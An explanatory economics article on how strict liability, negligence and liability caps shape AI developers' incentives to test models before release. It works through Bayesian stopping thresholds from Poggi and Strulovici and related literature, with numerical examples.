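# Do liability rules make AI developers test dangerous models enough before release?

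## Testing before release and the limits of paying for harm

Pre-release evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Testers may give the model tasks that a malicious user could use to do damage, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a toxic agent, and measure how far it gets. They may also let it use software tools unsupervised and check whether it stays within its instructions. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model misbehave, often by looking for ways around its safeguards. This testing takes staff, computing power and time, and a bad result can lead the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it.

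A developer therefore has reasons to stop testing early. Liability law gives it a reason to continue, because it may have to pay for harm that its product causes. A developer that thinks its model may be dangerous has more to lose than one confident that its model is safe, and so has more reason to test. The question is whether it tests enough, meaning that its evidence at release would satisfy a decision-maker who bore every cost of the decision, including the harm to outsiders.

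### Beliefs before and after a test

A developer's prior is the probability it gives to its model being dangerous before it runs the tests, and its posterior is the probability it gives after taking the results into account. For example, a developer might have a prior of 1 percent and a test that gives a warning for 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe. The test gives a warning for 7 of the dangerous models and 99 of the safe ones, so the posterior after a warning is 7 in 106, or 6.6 percent, and the model is still probably safe. The test gives a clean result for 3 dangerous models and 891 safe ones, so a clean result lowers the posterior to 3 in 894, or about 0.3 percent, but doesn't rule out danger.

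Evidence is easier to combine using odds. The developer starts at odds of 1 to 99 that the model is dangerous. A warning multiplies those odds by seven, because dangerous models trigger it seven times as often as safe ones, and a clean result divides them by three. Statisticians measure these shifts in nats, where one nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.72. A clean result provides 1.1 nats of evidence for safety, and three clean results on independent tests of the same quality would provide 3.3. The launch threshold is the posterior, or the equivalent amount of evidence, at which a firm stops testing and releases the model. The lower the posterior a firm requires, the more evidence of safety it must collect before release.

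### Strict liability and negligence

Courts use two main rules to decide who pays for an accident. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard, called due care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, reports that negligence is the usual rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

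An example from Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, shows how strict liability and negligence can lead to the same level of care. An accident would do harm of 100. Its probability is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 percent with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. A strictly liable firm bears those same totals and chooses moderate care. Under negligence, with the standard set at moderate care, a firm that meets the standard spends 3 and owes nothing, while a firm that takes no care can expect to pay 15 in damages, so the firm again chooses moderate care.

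Liability law matters most when the victims are not the firm's customers. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, and Shavell shows that this pressure alone can make firms careful. But if an intruder uses an AI model to steal records from a hospital that never bought anything from the developer, the developer's prices will not reflect the hospital's loss.

### The full-liability benchmark

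So far we have assumed that the firm knows its risks and chooses how careful to be. Testing is a different decision, because the firm spends money to learn its risks. The standard reference is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports his result as follows. Strict liability leads firms to acquire the socially right amount of information and then to take the right amount of care.

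Suppose that, for the developer with the 1 percent prior, a release is worth 5 both to it and to society, and a dangerous model does harm of 1,000. Releasing an untested model has an expected harm of 10, which exceeds the gain of 5, so without a test the developer should not release it. With the test, the developer can release the model after a clean result and withhold it after a warning. Over 1,000 such models, that means 894 releases worth 4,470, less 3,000 in harm from the three dangerous models that pass the test. The net gain is 1,470, or 1.47 per model, so society should pay up to 1.47 per model for the test. A developer that must pay for all the harm makes the same calculation. It pays for the test if it buys it, and if it doesn't, it either risks damages or loses the value of a good model it withholds. It therefore buys the test whenever society would want it to.

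Shavell's benchmark assumes that firms have no insurance and are risk-neutral, meaning that they weigh a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 10. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that a firm may then prefer not to learn how risky it is, because it might discover that it is a costly risk, whereas an ignorant firm can buy insurance at an average price. They add that a policy with a rebate for firms that become informed and take the extra care would remove the problem. Their model still assumes that the firm can pay for the largest harm it might cause, an assumption that matters more for AI.

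### Why negligence can change the incentive to test

Under negligence, a test can be worth more or less to the firm than to society. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, found that firms seek too much advice about their liability under this rule and the right amount under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle say this excess arises because a firm that meets the standard avoids all liability. Knowing the standard saves the firm money, but the part that would otherwise have gone to victims is no gain to society. Shavell (1992) considered several versions of the negligence rule and concluded that the outcome depends on the details of the rule.

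The three levels of care from the earlier example are enough to show how much the details matter. Let the harm now be either 80 or 200, with equal chances, and let a study reveal which. A firm without the study does best for society by taking moderate care, at a total cost of 17. A firm with the study takes moderate care if the harm is 80 and high care if it is 200, at an average total cost of 16.5. The study is worth 0.5 to society. Its worth to the firm depends on what the court demands:

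| Rule | Firm's cost without the study | Firm's average cost with the study | Value of the study to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 17 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Negligence: failing to investigate is itself negligent | 17 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Negligence: the standard is the care an informed firm would take | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Negligence: the standard depends on what the firm actually knew | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

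In every negligence row, the informed firm meets the standard and pays only for its care, which averages 4.5. If failing to investigate counts as negligence, the uninformed firm pays for all the harm, so it would spend up to 12.5 on a study worth 0.5. If the court holds it to the care of an informed firm, it spends least by always taking high care. In the last row, it can take moderate care and owe nothing, whereas the study might oblige it to take high care, so it is better off ignorant and would refuse even a free study. An AI developer's incentive to test therefore depends heavily on whether courts judge it by what it knew or by what it should have found out.

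Courts may also misjudge whether a firm investigated enough, because they have to estimate what an investigation would have cost at the time and how likely it was to find something. Shavell expects mistakes in both estimates, with opposite effects on firms. A firm unsure what a court will later consider adequate may do too much research. But a firm may ignore an opportunity to reduce a risk if it believes no court will ever learn of it, especially since starting to investigate could create evidence that the opportunity existed.

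### When the harm is larger than the firm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes, even if it has some assets. In his example, a party with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. Shavell argues that such firms take up risky activities they should avoid. For example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only its own assets. Such firms also take too little care once they have started.

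Suppose the AI developer in the earlier example has total assets of 10, including the 5 it would earn from the release. The harm is still 1,000, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer pays 10 and the victims go without the other 990. Releasing the model untested costs the developer 0.1 in expectation and earns it 5. Even if a test gives a warning, raising the probability that the model is dangerous to 6.6 percent, the developer's expected payment is only 0.66. It would release the model whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing to it, although it is worth 1.47 to society. A warning would affect the developer's decision only if it stood to lose at least about 76.

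Lack of money is one form of limited liability, which is any limit on what a firm can be made to pay. The liability cap, *l*, is the most a firm can lose if its product causes harm, and *L* is the harm itself. In the example, *l* is 10 and *L* is 1,000. A statute that limits damages would affect the developer's calculation in the same way as a lack of money. A chance of never facing a claim would have partly the same effect. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives both inability to pay and the possibility that victims will not sue as reasons why liability alone leaves too much risk.

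The choice of liability rule makes some difference to how much care a firm takes when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. In the first accident example, with harm of 100, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability of an accident by five percentage points. Under strict liability, moderate care is worthwhile only for a firm with more than 60 to lose. Under negligence, it frees the firm from liability entirely, so it is worthwhile for any firm with more than 20 to lose. Neither rule would lead the developer with 10 to take moderate care. Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, but he assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that when care costs money, firms take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. Testing an AI model costs a good deal of money, so Shavell's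 ranking may not apply to it.

That developer would also choose not to insure, because 99 percent of the premium for the full 1,000 would pay for harm that it would otherwise never bear. A legal duty to insure could restore the incentive, but Shavell says the insurer must be able to observe the firm's care and set the premium accordingly. If it cannot, an insured firm has even less reason to be careful than one that risks losing its own small assets. Insurers of AI developers would therefore have to be able to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Shavell's other remedies include minimum assets for anyone entering the activity, liability for parent companies and other parties with some control over the firm, and direct safety regulation.

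### Lead paint and the question of enough

A developer with 10 to lose who could cause 1,000 of harm is an extreme case, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A large firm may be able to pay for a lot of harm, but not for the worst its product might do. It can also keep gathering evidence until it is satisfied, rather than just deciding whether to run a single test. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies such a firm and is the source of the central result here. The paper covers dangerous products in general and does not discuss AI.

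Poggi and Strulovici open with the example of lead paint. By their account, a California court in 2019 ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with the dangers of paint sold decades earlier, before the 1978 ban. The argument was that the company and other paint makers "knew or should have known" of the danger. Showing that a firm knew requires evidence of what it privately believed many years ago, which is hard for outsiders to establish. Whether it should have known depends on whether it did enough research before selling the product, which Poggi and Strulovici suggest is perhaps easier to assess. They analyze penalties that depend on that research and are due only if harm occurs. They prove that firms that initially think their product is more likely to be dangerous always gather more evidence before launching. They also find that when the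 most a firm can lose is less than the harm, it launches on weaker evidence than society would want, even under the largest penalty the law allows.

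## Why a cap on liability makes a firm stop testing too early

A firm that tests a product step by step must decide after each result whether another test is worth its cost. The statistician Abraham Wald analyzed such decisions in 1945. Poggi and Strulovici apply his analysis to a firm that bears only part of the harm it may cause, and compare when it stops testing with when society would want it to stop.

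### The firm's problem

The firm starts with a prior probability, θ, that its product is dangerous, and outsiders do not know θ. It then collects evidence, summarized by a running score, *x*, that starts at zero. On average, the score rises by 1 per unit of time if the product is dangerous and falls by 1 if it is safe. Random noise of size σ pushes the score above or below this trend, so a dangerous product can look safe for a while. For an AI developer, the score could combine the results of thousands of small tests, rising a little each time the AI model does something harmful and falling a little each time it does not.

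Testing costs *c* per unit of time. The firm can stop testing at any time and either launch the product or abandon it. Abandoning earns nothing, and launching earns a profit of π. If a launched product is dangerous, it causes harm of *L*, for which the firm pays a penalty of at most *l*. If no harm occurs, the firm pays no penalty, however little it tested. Society bears the same testing cost, but it gains β from a launch instead of π and bears the full harm *L*.

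In this version, a dangerous product always causes harm. Poggi and Strulovici point out that the results don't depend on this assumption, because *L* and *l* can stand for expected amounts. If a dangerous AI model led to a disaster one time in twenty, *L* would be a twentieth of the damage and *l* a twentieth of the largest possible payment.

A running cost is only one way to model the burden of testing. In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), a firm divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, so more investigation lowers the chance that there will be a product to launch. An AI developer with few spare researchers would therefore have a high *c*, even if the tests themselves cost little to run.

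*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes capped strict liability for AI developers, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. It defends the cap by arguing that solvency usually limits what a firm pays anyway. The harm could well exceed what a firm can pay. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the AI industry itself recognizes that advanced systems could cause catastrophes, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

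### From the score to the posterior

Write *p* for the firm's posterior. When the score stands at *x*, the log-odds that the product is dangerous are

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + 2*x*/σ²

The first term on the right is the logit of θ, which is the prior in log-odds. The second term is the evidence from testing, in nats. When σ is 2, a score of −2 provides one nat of evidence for safety. When σ is 4, the firm needs a score of −8 for the same nat, and on average has to test a safe product four times as long to get it.

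The formula depends on the firm's score but not on how long the firm took to reach it. Safe and dangerous products drift at the same speed in opposite directions, so a score of −2 is equally good evidence after a day or a year. If danger comes in degrees, there is a range of possible drifts instead of two. Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2015) study this case in *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion*. The tester's posterior then depends on time as well as the score, the best stopping points change as testing goes on, and there is generally no explicit formula for them.

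When there are only two possibilities, the firm's best plan is to pick a low score at which it will launch and a high score at which it will abandon the model, and to keep testing while the score stays between them. The launch threshold is the low score expressed as a posterior probability.

### Why the largest penalty is still too small

Suppose the firm must pay *l*, the most the cap allows, whenever its product causes harm, whatever tests it ran. Of all flat penalties within the cap, this one brings the firm closest to bearing the whole harm. Poggi and Strulovici show in their Proposition 1 that the firm still launches too early, whatever its prior, and they call this result "recklessness".

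The proof assumes that *l*/π is less than *L*/β, meaning that the harm is larger relative to society's benefit than the penalty is relative to the firm's profit. This holds if β equals π, since *l* is less than *L*. It can also hold when society gains more from the launch than the firm does.

At a posterior of *p*, launching is worth π − *pl* to the firm and β − *pL* to society. Poggi and Strulovici turn the firm's payoff into society's by subtracting a fixed amount and then multiplying:

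β − *pL* = (*L*/*l*) × [(π − *pl*) − (π − β*l*/*L*)]

The assumption makes the amount subtracted, π − β*l*/*L*, positive. A firm close to launching loses this amount for certain if it launches now, but if it keeps testing, it may avoid the loss because the tests may lead it to abandon the product. The subtraction therefore makes further testing more attractive, and the firm waits for a lower posterior before it launches.

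Multiplying by *L*/*l* scales up every payoff but leaves the cost of testing unchanged. Making the payoffs ten times as large affects the firm's choices in the same way as making testing ten times cheaper. When testing is cheaper, the firm collects more evidence before making either decision, so the multiplication cannot make the launch threshold laxer. The subtraction has already made it stricter, so society's threshold must be stricter than the firm's.

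The same algebra applies in reverse to a firm whose liability is capped. A developer that can lose only a hundredth of the harm behaves as society would if testing cost a hundred times as much and launching earned a bonus.

Proposition 1 concerns only the evidence at launch. The firm may abandon a model too early or too late, because the launch bonus makes it slower to give up and the smaller stakes make it quicker. The proposition also does not prove that the flat maximum is the best penalty available. A court that could observe the evidence might do better by charging less to firms that had collected more of it.

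### How much evidence is missing

Poggi and Strulovici show which threshold is stricter but do not calculate the gap. Standard methods for stopping problems give it. Let *V*(*p*) be what the firm expects to gain, from a posterior of *p* onward, if it continues in the best way. During a short spell of testing, the expected rise in *V* must exactly cover the cost. The posterior is no more likely on balance to rise than to fall, so any expected gain has to come from the curvature of *V*. This gives

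*V*″(*p*) = *k*/[*p*²(1 − *p*)²], where *k* = *c*σ²/2

The constant *k* is the average cost of one nat. Evidence accumulates at 2/σ² nats per unit of time, so a nat takes σ²/2 units of time, at a cost of *c* each. Integrating twice gives

*V*(*p*) = *k*(2*p* − 1) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *Ap* + *B*

In *A sequential test for the drift of a Brownian motion*, Zhitlukhin (2020) derives the same expression with the opposite sign because he minimizes costs.

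The constants *A* and *B* and the two thresholds are still unknown, and four conditions determine them. At the launch threshold *V* must equal the payoff from launching, π − *pl*, and must have the same slope, −*l*. At the abandonment threshold both its value and its slope must be zero. The slopes have to match because a kink would mean that the firm could gain by moving the threshold slightly. Let *a* be the odds of danger at which the firm launches and *b* the odds at which it abandons. Eliminating *A* and *B* then leaves two equations:

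ln(*b*/*a*) + *b* − *a* = π/*k*

ln(*b*/*a*) + 1/*a* − 1/*b* = (*l* − π)/*k*

Society's thresholds satisfy the same equations with β in place of π and *L* in place of *l*.

When tests are cheap, *k* is small and the right-hand sides are large. The second equation then requires *a* to be tiny, at about *k*/(*l* − π), and for odds that small the posterior is nearly equal to the odds. To see why the firm stops there, suppose it collects a little more evidence, say a hundredth of a nat. This costs 0.01*k* and lowers the posterior at launch by about 0.01*p*. For each additional dangerous product it abandons, the firm avoids the penalty *l* but gives up the profit π, so it saves 0.01*p*(*l* − π). The firm stops when this saving no longer covers the cost, which happens when *p* equals *k*/(*l* − π).

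When tests are very costly, the two thresholds converge and the firm hardly tests at all. It launches if the expected penalty is less than the profit, that is, if *p* is below π/*l*.

| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching a safe product | π | β |
| Net loss from launching a dangerous product | *l* − π | *L* − β |
| Launch threshold when tests are cheap | about *k*/(*l* − π) | about *k*/(*L* − β) |
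| Launch threshold when tests are very costly | close to π/*l* | close to β/*L* |

With cheap tests, the firm's shortfall is the logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds:

shortfall ≈ ln[(*L* − β)/(*l* − π)] nats

Cheaper tests lead the firm to collect more evidence, but they raise the amount society would want just as much, so the cost of testing doesn't change how far the firm falls short.

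The developer described earlier has 5 to gain from a release and 10 to lose, and the possible harm is 1,000. If society's benefit is also 5, the shortfall is ln(995/5), or 5.3 nats, which is nearly five more clean results on the test from that example. The costly-test thresholds, 50 percent for the developer and 0.5 percent for society, are also 5.3 nats apart. For costs in between, the exact equations give a somewhat larger gap, at most about 5.8 nats.

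Most of that shortfall, ln(*L*/*l*) or 4.6 nats, comes from the smaller stakes. The launch bonus adds the other 0.7. If a firm's possible penalty is many times its profit, the bonus adds little, so the shortfall is close to ln(*L*/*l*). For such a firm, the shortfall is about 2.3 nats of evidence with a cap at a tenth of the harm, and about 6.9 with a cap at a thousandth.

A cap can do a lot of damage even where the testing the firm skips would have been a minor expense. If a nat of evidence costs 0.01, the developer in the example launches at a posterior probability of danger of about 0.2 percent, which leaves an expected harm of 2. The best stopping point for society is about 0.001 percent, where the expected harm is 0.01. The extra evidence would cost around 0.05.

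The calculation assumes that each unit of testing is as informative as the last. If an AI developer's tests all miss the same danger, repeating them will stop adding evidence, and the cost of another nat of evidence will rise until someone designs a different kind of test.

It also treats the launch as final. That fits a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, but a developer that runs its model only on its own computers can withdraw it later. Zhitlukhin analyzes a tester who can reverse a decision but is penalized for doing so, and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In his numerical example, the tester first commits when just under 70 percent sure, and later reverses only when nearly 80 percent sure of the opposite. The option to withdraw can justify an earlier launch if mistakes do their damage gradually, but it helps little if the harm is complete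 before anyone notices it.

### When the firm never tests

The formula for the shortfall does not apply when *l* is no larger than π. The firm would then launch even if it were certain that its product was dangerous, because it would still earn π − *l*, which is zero or more. Since no test result could change its decision, it has no reason to test. The equations have no solution in this case, because the left-hand side of the second is always positive and the right-hand side is zero or negative.

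Poggi and Strulovici mention that a firm facing no penalty launches immediately. The firm also launches immediately under any penalty up to its profit. Shavell similarly proved that under strict liability, a party with few enough assets takes no care.

A developer's belief that its model is dangerous can lead it to test more only if it has more to lose from harm than to gain from the launch. Otherwise, it will not test, whether it puts the chance of danger at 1 percent or 90 percent.

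That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because *l* is an expected amount. Suppose a dangerous model leads to a disaster one time in twenty, and victims can prove the cause in half of those cases. The firm then expects to pay a fortieth of its maximum liability, so testing is worth something to it only if that maximum is more than forty times its profit. A firm whose only asset is the income from one product would fail the condition even if harm and proof were both certain, since it could lose no more than that income.

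When the cap *l* is only slightly above the firm's profit π, small changes in the cap have large effects. For a firm with a profit of 5 and cheap tests, raising *l* from 6 to 7 doubles *l* − π and so halves the posterior at which the firm launches. Raising *l* from 100 to 101 lowers that posterior by about 1 percent.

### When others gain more than the developer

Proposition 1 depends on the assumption that *l*/π is less than *L*/β, or equivalently that β/π is less than *L*/*l*. For example, if the harm is ten times what the firm can be made to pay, society's benefit from the launch must be less than ten times the firm's profit.

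That assumption often fails for new technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the economist William Nordhaus's research, gives his estimate that after the Second World War, American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains from their innovations. At that rate, β would be about 45 times π, and the assumption would hold only for harms more than 45 times the cap.

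In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate from the answers that users in the United States were gaining $116 billion a year in mid-2025, beyond what they paid. Worldwide consumer revenue that year was about $14.2 billion. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, the total benefit would have been about nine times that profit. The estimate for American users rose to $172 billion in March 2026, and Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026.

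These figures come from hypothetical choices, and a minority of users accounts for much of the total. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, but the median user wanted about $11. The revenue figure also leaves out sales to businesses. A more serious problem is that the survey values all AI chatbots together, whereas β in the model is the benefit of launching one product. Society's gain from a new AI model depends on what people could use without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the average user may find the tools largely interchangeable. If so, a new AI model that mainly wins customers from its rivals could add less to society's benefit than to its developer's profit, and the assumption would hold easily. It might not hold for an AI model that did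 something no other could do.

The firm's threshold can still be wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose that *l*/π equals *L*/β, so that the firm's payoffs are a scaled-down copy of society's. The firm then gets no launch bonus, but it still has too little at stake. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) examines this case in a related model where firms can also withdraw products after launch. It finds that such a firm undervalues information, experiments too little and launches its product too early.

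With cheap tests, the shortfall formula gives a weaker condition for launching too early than the one Poggi and Strulovici assume. The firm launches too early whenever *L* − *l* is greater than β − π, which means the harm it would not pay for exceeds the benefit it would not collect. Suppose a firm would make a profit of 5 and can pay 500 of a possible harm of 1,000, while society's benefit is 100. The assumption fails, since *l*/π is 100 and *L*/β is only 10, but with cheap tests the firm still launches on 0.6 nats too little evidence. With very costly tests, the firm is too cautious instead. It refuses to launch above a posterior probability of harm of 1 percent, while society would accept up to 10 percent. According to the exact equations, the firm's error changes direction when a nat costs nearly 6, which is more than its profit from the launch.

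Testing can also have no value to society if the benefit to others is large enough. Once β reaches *L*, society would want the launch even if harm were certain. Figueroa and colleagues likewise find that firms and regulators both have less reason to investigate a product when its social value exceeds its expected harm.

Henry and colleagues conclude that liability should be lenient for activities that greatly benefit others, and should sometimes be removed altogether. They mention that governments agreed to protect makers of COVID-19 vaccines from legal claims. Their argument assumes a legal system that can make firms pay for all the harm they do but may choose to charge them less. A firm that cannot pay gets the same leniency even if no one has decided that it is justified for that product. Henry and colleagues also find that the right degree of leniency depends on initial beliefs about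 the product. The priority is to encourage experiments if the product looks unpromising, and to discourage an early launch if it looks good.

The concern about discouraging experiments applies to the abandonment threshold. When tests cost little, a firm gives up once the odds of danger reach about π/*k*, whereas society would continue until they reach about β/*k*. The firm with a profit of 5 and a social benefit of 100 drops a suspect product 3 nats too soon. It also launches a reassuring one 0.6 nats too soon. A higher penalty would correct the early launch but would do almost nothing about the early abandonment, which happens because the firm would keep so little of the benefit.

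## What a higher prior changes and what it leaves unchanged

Under a flat penalty, the launch and abandonment thresholds depend on the firm's profit, the penalty and the cost of testing, but not on the prior. Two firms that differ only in how dangerous they initially think their products are will therefore launch at the same posterior. The more suspicious firm starts further from that posterior, so it needs more evidence of safety to reach it.

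Poggi and Strulovici prove that the same ordering holds for a much wider range of penalties, including ones that shrink as the firm collects more evidence. Under these penalties, firms with different priors may launch at different posteriors, so the simple argument no longer works.

### Why a more suspicious firm keeps testing

The proof depends on Poggi and Strulovici's Lemma 1, which compares launching now with testing for longer. More testing can benefit the firm only if the product is dangerous, because the tests may then keep the firm from launching it. If the product is safe, the firm would never have owed a penalty, so more testing only adds expense and the risk of abandoning a good product after a false alarm. A firm that thinks its product is more likely to be dangerous therefore has more reason to test.

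Suppose a firm would earn 1 from a launch and pay 10 if the product did harm. It can run one test, which costs 0.05. As in the first example, the test gives a warning for 70 percent of dangerous products and 10 percent of safe ones. The firm abandons the product after a warning.

| | Payoff from launching now | Average payoff from testing first | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is safe | 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
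| Product is dangerous | −9 | −2.75 | 6.25 |

At a posterior of *p*, the average gain from testing is 6.25*p* − 0.15(1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* is above 2.3 percent, so a firm at 2 percent would launch without testing, and a firm at 5 percent would test first.

Poggi and Strulovici's proof has the same structure, but it replaces the single test with any plan to continue testing until the score reaches some lower or upper level. Such a plan always has a negative gain if the product is safe. If its average gain is zero or more for some firm, its gain if the product is dangerous must be positive, so the average must rise with *p*. The penalty applies only if the product is dangerous, so the proof works however the penalty varies with the evidence.

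Their Proposition 2 follows from this lemma. Suppose two firms with priors of 1 percent and 10 percent face the same penalty schedule. At every score where the first firm would rather test than launch, the second firm has a higher posterior, so it would rather test too. The second firm therefore cannot launch on weaker evidence than the first. It may launch on the same evidence if the penalty drops sharply at a certain score, because firms with a range of priors may all stop testing there. Under a flat penalty, the firm with the higher prior always collects more evidence.

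The proposition covers every "admissible" schedule, where each firm launches if its score falls low enough and abandons the product if its score rises high enough. This excludes absurd schedules, such as one that pays firms a large reward for launching products that did badly in tests.

Lemma 1 compares testing with launching, but not with abandoning the product. In the single-test example, a firm with a posterior of 90 percent would lose 8 on average by launching, 2.39 by testing first, and nothing by abandoning the product, so it abandons the product without testing. Proposition 2 therefore describes the evidence behind products that reach the market, not how much testing firms do in total.

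### A fee that reverses the order

The ordering also depends on the firm paying only if harm occurs. Poggi and Strulovici show this with an example in which the firm pays a fee at launch, whether or not the product later does harm, and the fee is lower if the firm has stronger evidence of safety. To keep the example simple, they assume that one firm knows its product is safe and another knows its product is dangerous.

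The safe product's score tends to move toward the level of evidence required for the lower fee, so its maker can expect to reach that level fairly quickly. The dangerous product's score tends to move away from it, so its maker would have to test for longer and might never get there. Poggi and Strulovici choose the fees so that the safe product's maker is willing to collect the stronger evidence, while the dangerous product's maker prefers to pay more and launch on weaker evidence.

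A penalty for harm cannot have this effect, because a firm that knows its product is safe will never pay the penalty and so has no reason to test to reduce it. But a government that charged AI developers a license fee, with a discount for good test results, might create the problem in the example. Developers with reassuring early results would keep testing to earn the discount, while those with worrying results might pay the full fee and release their models.

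### One firm with four priors

Poggi and Strulovici prove the ordering without numbers, but the threshold equations can be solved for a particular case. Suppose the firm's profit and society's benefit are both 1, the cap is 10, the harm is 1,000, and a nat of evidence costs 0.01. The firm then launches at a posterior of about 0.112 percent, whereas society would want it to wait until the posterior fell to about 0.001 percent. Both would abandon the product at about 99 percent.

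Expected spending takes one more step. A firm with a prior of 10 percent ends its tests at a posterior of either 0.112 percent or 98.9 percent. The posterior must equal the prior on average, so the firm launches 90 percent of the time and abandons the product 10 percent of the time. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, prove that the expected cost of testing depends only on these final posteriors and how often each occurs. When testing has a constant running cost, their formula is

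expected cost = *k* × [average of *N*(final posterior) − *N*(prior)], where *N*(*q*) = (2*q* − 1) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

Someone with a belief of *q* expects it to favor the truth by *N*(*q*) nats on average. *N*(*q*) is 1.76 at the prior of 10 percent, 6.77 at the launch threshold and 4.39 at the abandonment threshold. Its average at the end of testing is 6.54, so the firm expects to gain 4.78 nats from testing. At 0.01 each, they cost 0.048, or 4.8 percent of the firm's profit from a launch.

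The same steps give the figures for the other priors and for society:

| Prior | Evidence before launch, firm (nats) | Evidence before launch, society (nats) | Expected spending, firm (% of profit) | Expected spending, society (% of profit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The claim that worried developers make more effort could mean that they demand more evidence before launching, spend more on tests or release safer products. In this example, developers with a higher prior always demand more evidence. Spending on tests rises until the prior reaches about 36 percent, then falls, and the risk at launch stays the same. Only the first of these patterns is a general result in Poggi and Strulovici's paper.

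### Why the gap stays the same

A firm with a prior of 50 percent collects about three times as much evidence before launching as a firm with a prior of 1 percent. The higher prior changes where testing starts, which adds 4.6 nats both to the evidence the firm collects and to the evidence society requires. The firm therefore falls 4.7 nats short with either prior.

At every prior in the table, the odds of danger at launch are about 112 times what society would accept. The firm collects a larger share of the evidence society would want as the prior rises, from about a third at 1 percent to nearly three fifths at 50 percent. But that increase is a misleading sign of improvement, because the missing nats matter just as much at a higher prior.

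The gap would close only if the firm exaggerated the danger. Suppose the true chance of danger is 1 percent, so society would want 6.9 nats. The firm would demand that much only if it put the chance at 53 percent. This mistake would lead it to abandon few safe products, about 1.3 percent compared with about 0.01 percent under society's plan. But liability gives a firm no reason to overestimate the danger of its product, and developers may well underestimate it.

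The constant gap requires a flat penalty, because a penalty that varies with the evidence can lead firms with different priors to launch at different posteriors. It doesn't require every nat to cost the same. Morris and Strack also analyze testing that becomes cheaper as the tester becomes more certain, a common assumption in economics. The firm's and society's thresholds would then differ from those in the example, but each would still be a fixed posterior, so the gap would still be the same at every prior.

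The result would be worse if a developer began to run out of informative tests. Suppose every nat after the fifth costs twice as much. The firms with priors of 1 percent and 10 percent need fewer than five nats, so little changes for them. The firm with a prior of 50 percent has to buy some at the higher price, and it stops at a posterior of about 0.2 percent, twice as high as before. It still collects more evidence than the other two, as Lemma 1 implies, but releases a riskier product.

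### Why spending rises and then falls

A firm spends little on testing a product that it thinks is almost certainly safe or almost certainly dangerous, because it needs little evidence to decide whether to launch or abandon it. With a prior of 90 percent that a product is dangerous, the firm would need 9.0 nats of evidence for safety before it launched, but only 2.3 nats of evidence for danger before it abandoned the product. It abandons 91 percent of such products.

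The firm's expected spending on tests peaks at 5.7 percent of its profit, at a prior of about 36 percent. Society's preferred spending peaks at 9.2 percent, at a prior of about 18 percent. As the prior rises between these two points, the firm spends more while society would want it to spend less. The two amounts are therefore closest for the most suspect products. The firm spends 4.7 percentage points less than society would want at a prior of 1 percent, but 0.4 points less at 90 percent.

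A regulator could easily misread a developer's testing budget. The firm in the example spends more at a prior of 10 percent than at 90 percent, although it applies a much stricter standard to a product with the higher prior. Low spending may mean that the developer gave up on a bad product early, or that it was confident and released the product after a few tests.

The fall in spending also depends on the firm being able only to launch the product or abandon it. An AI developer can often make the product safer instead. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find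 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

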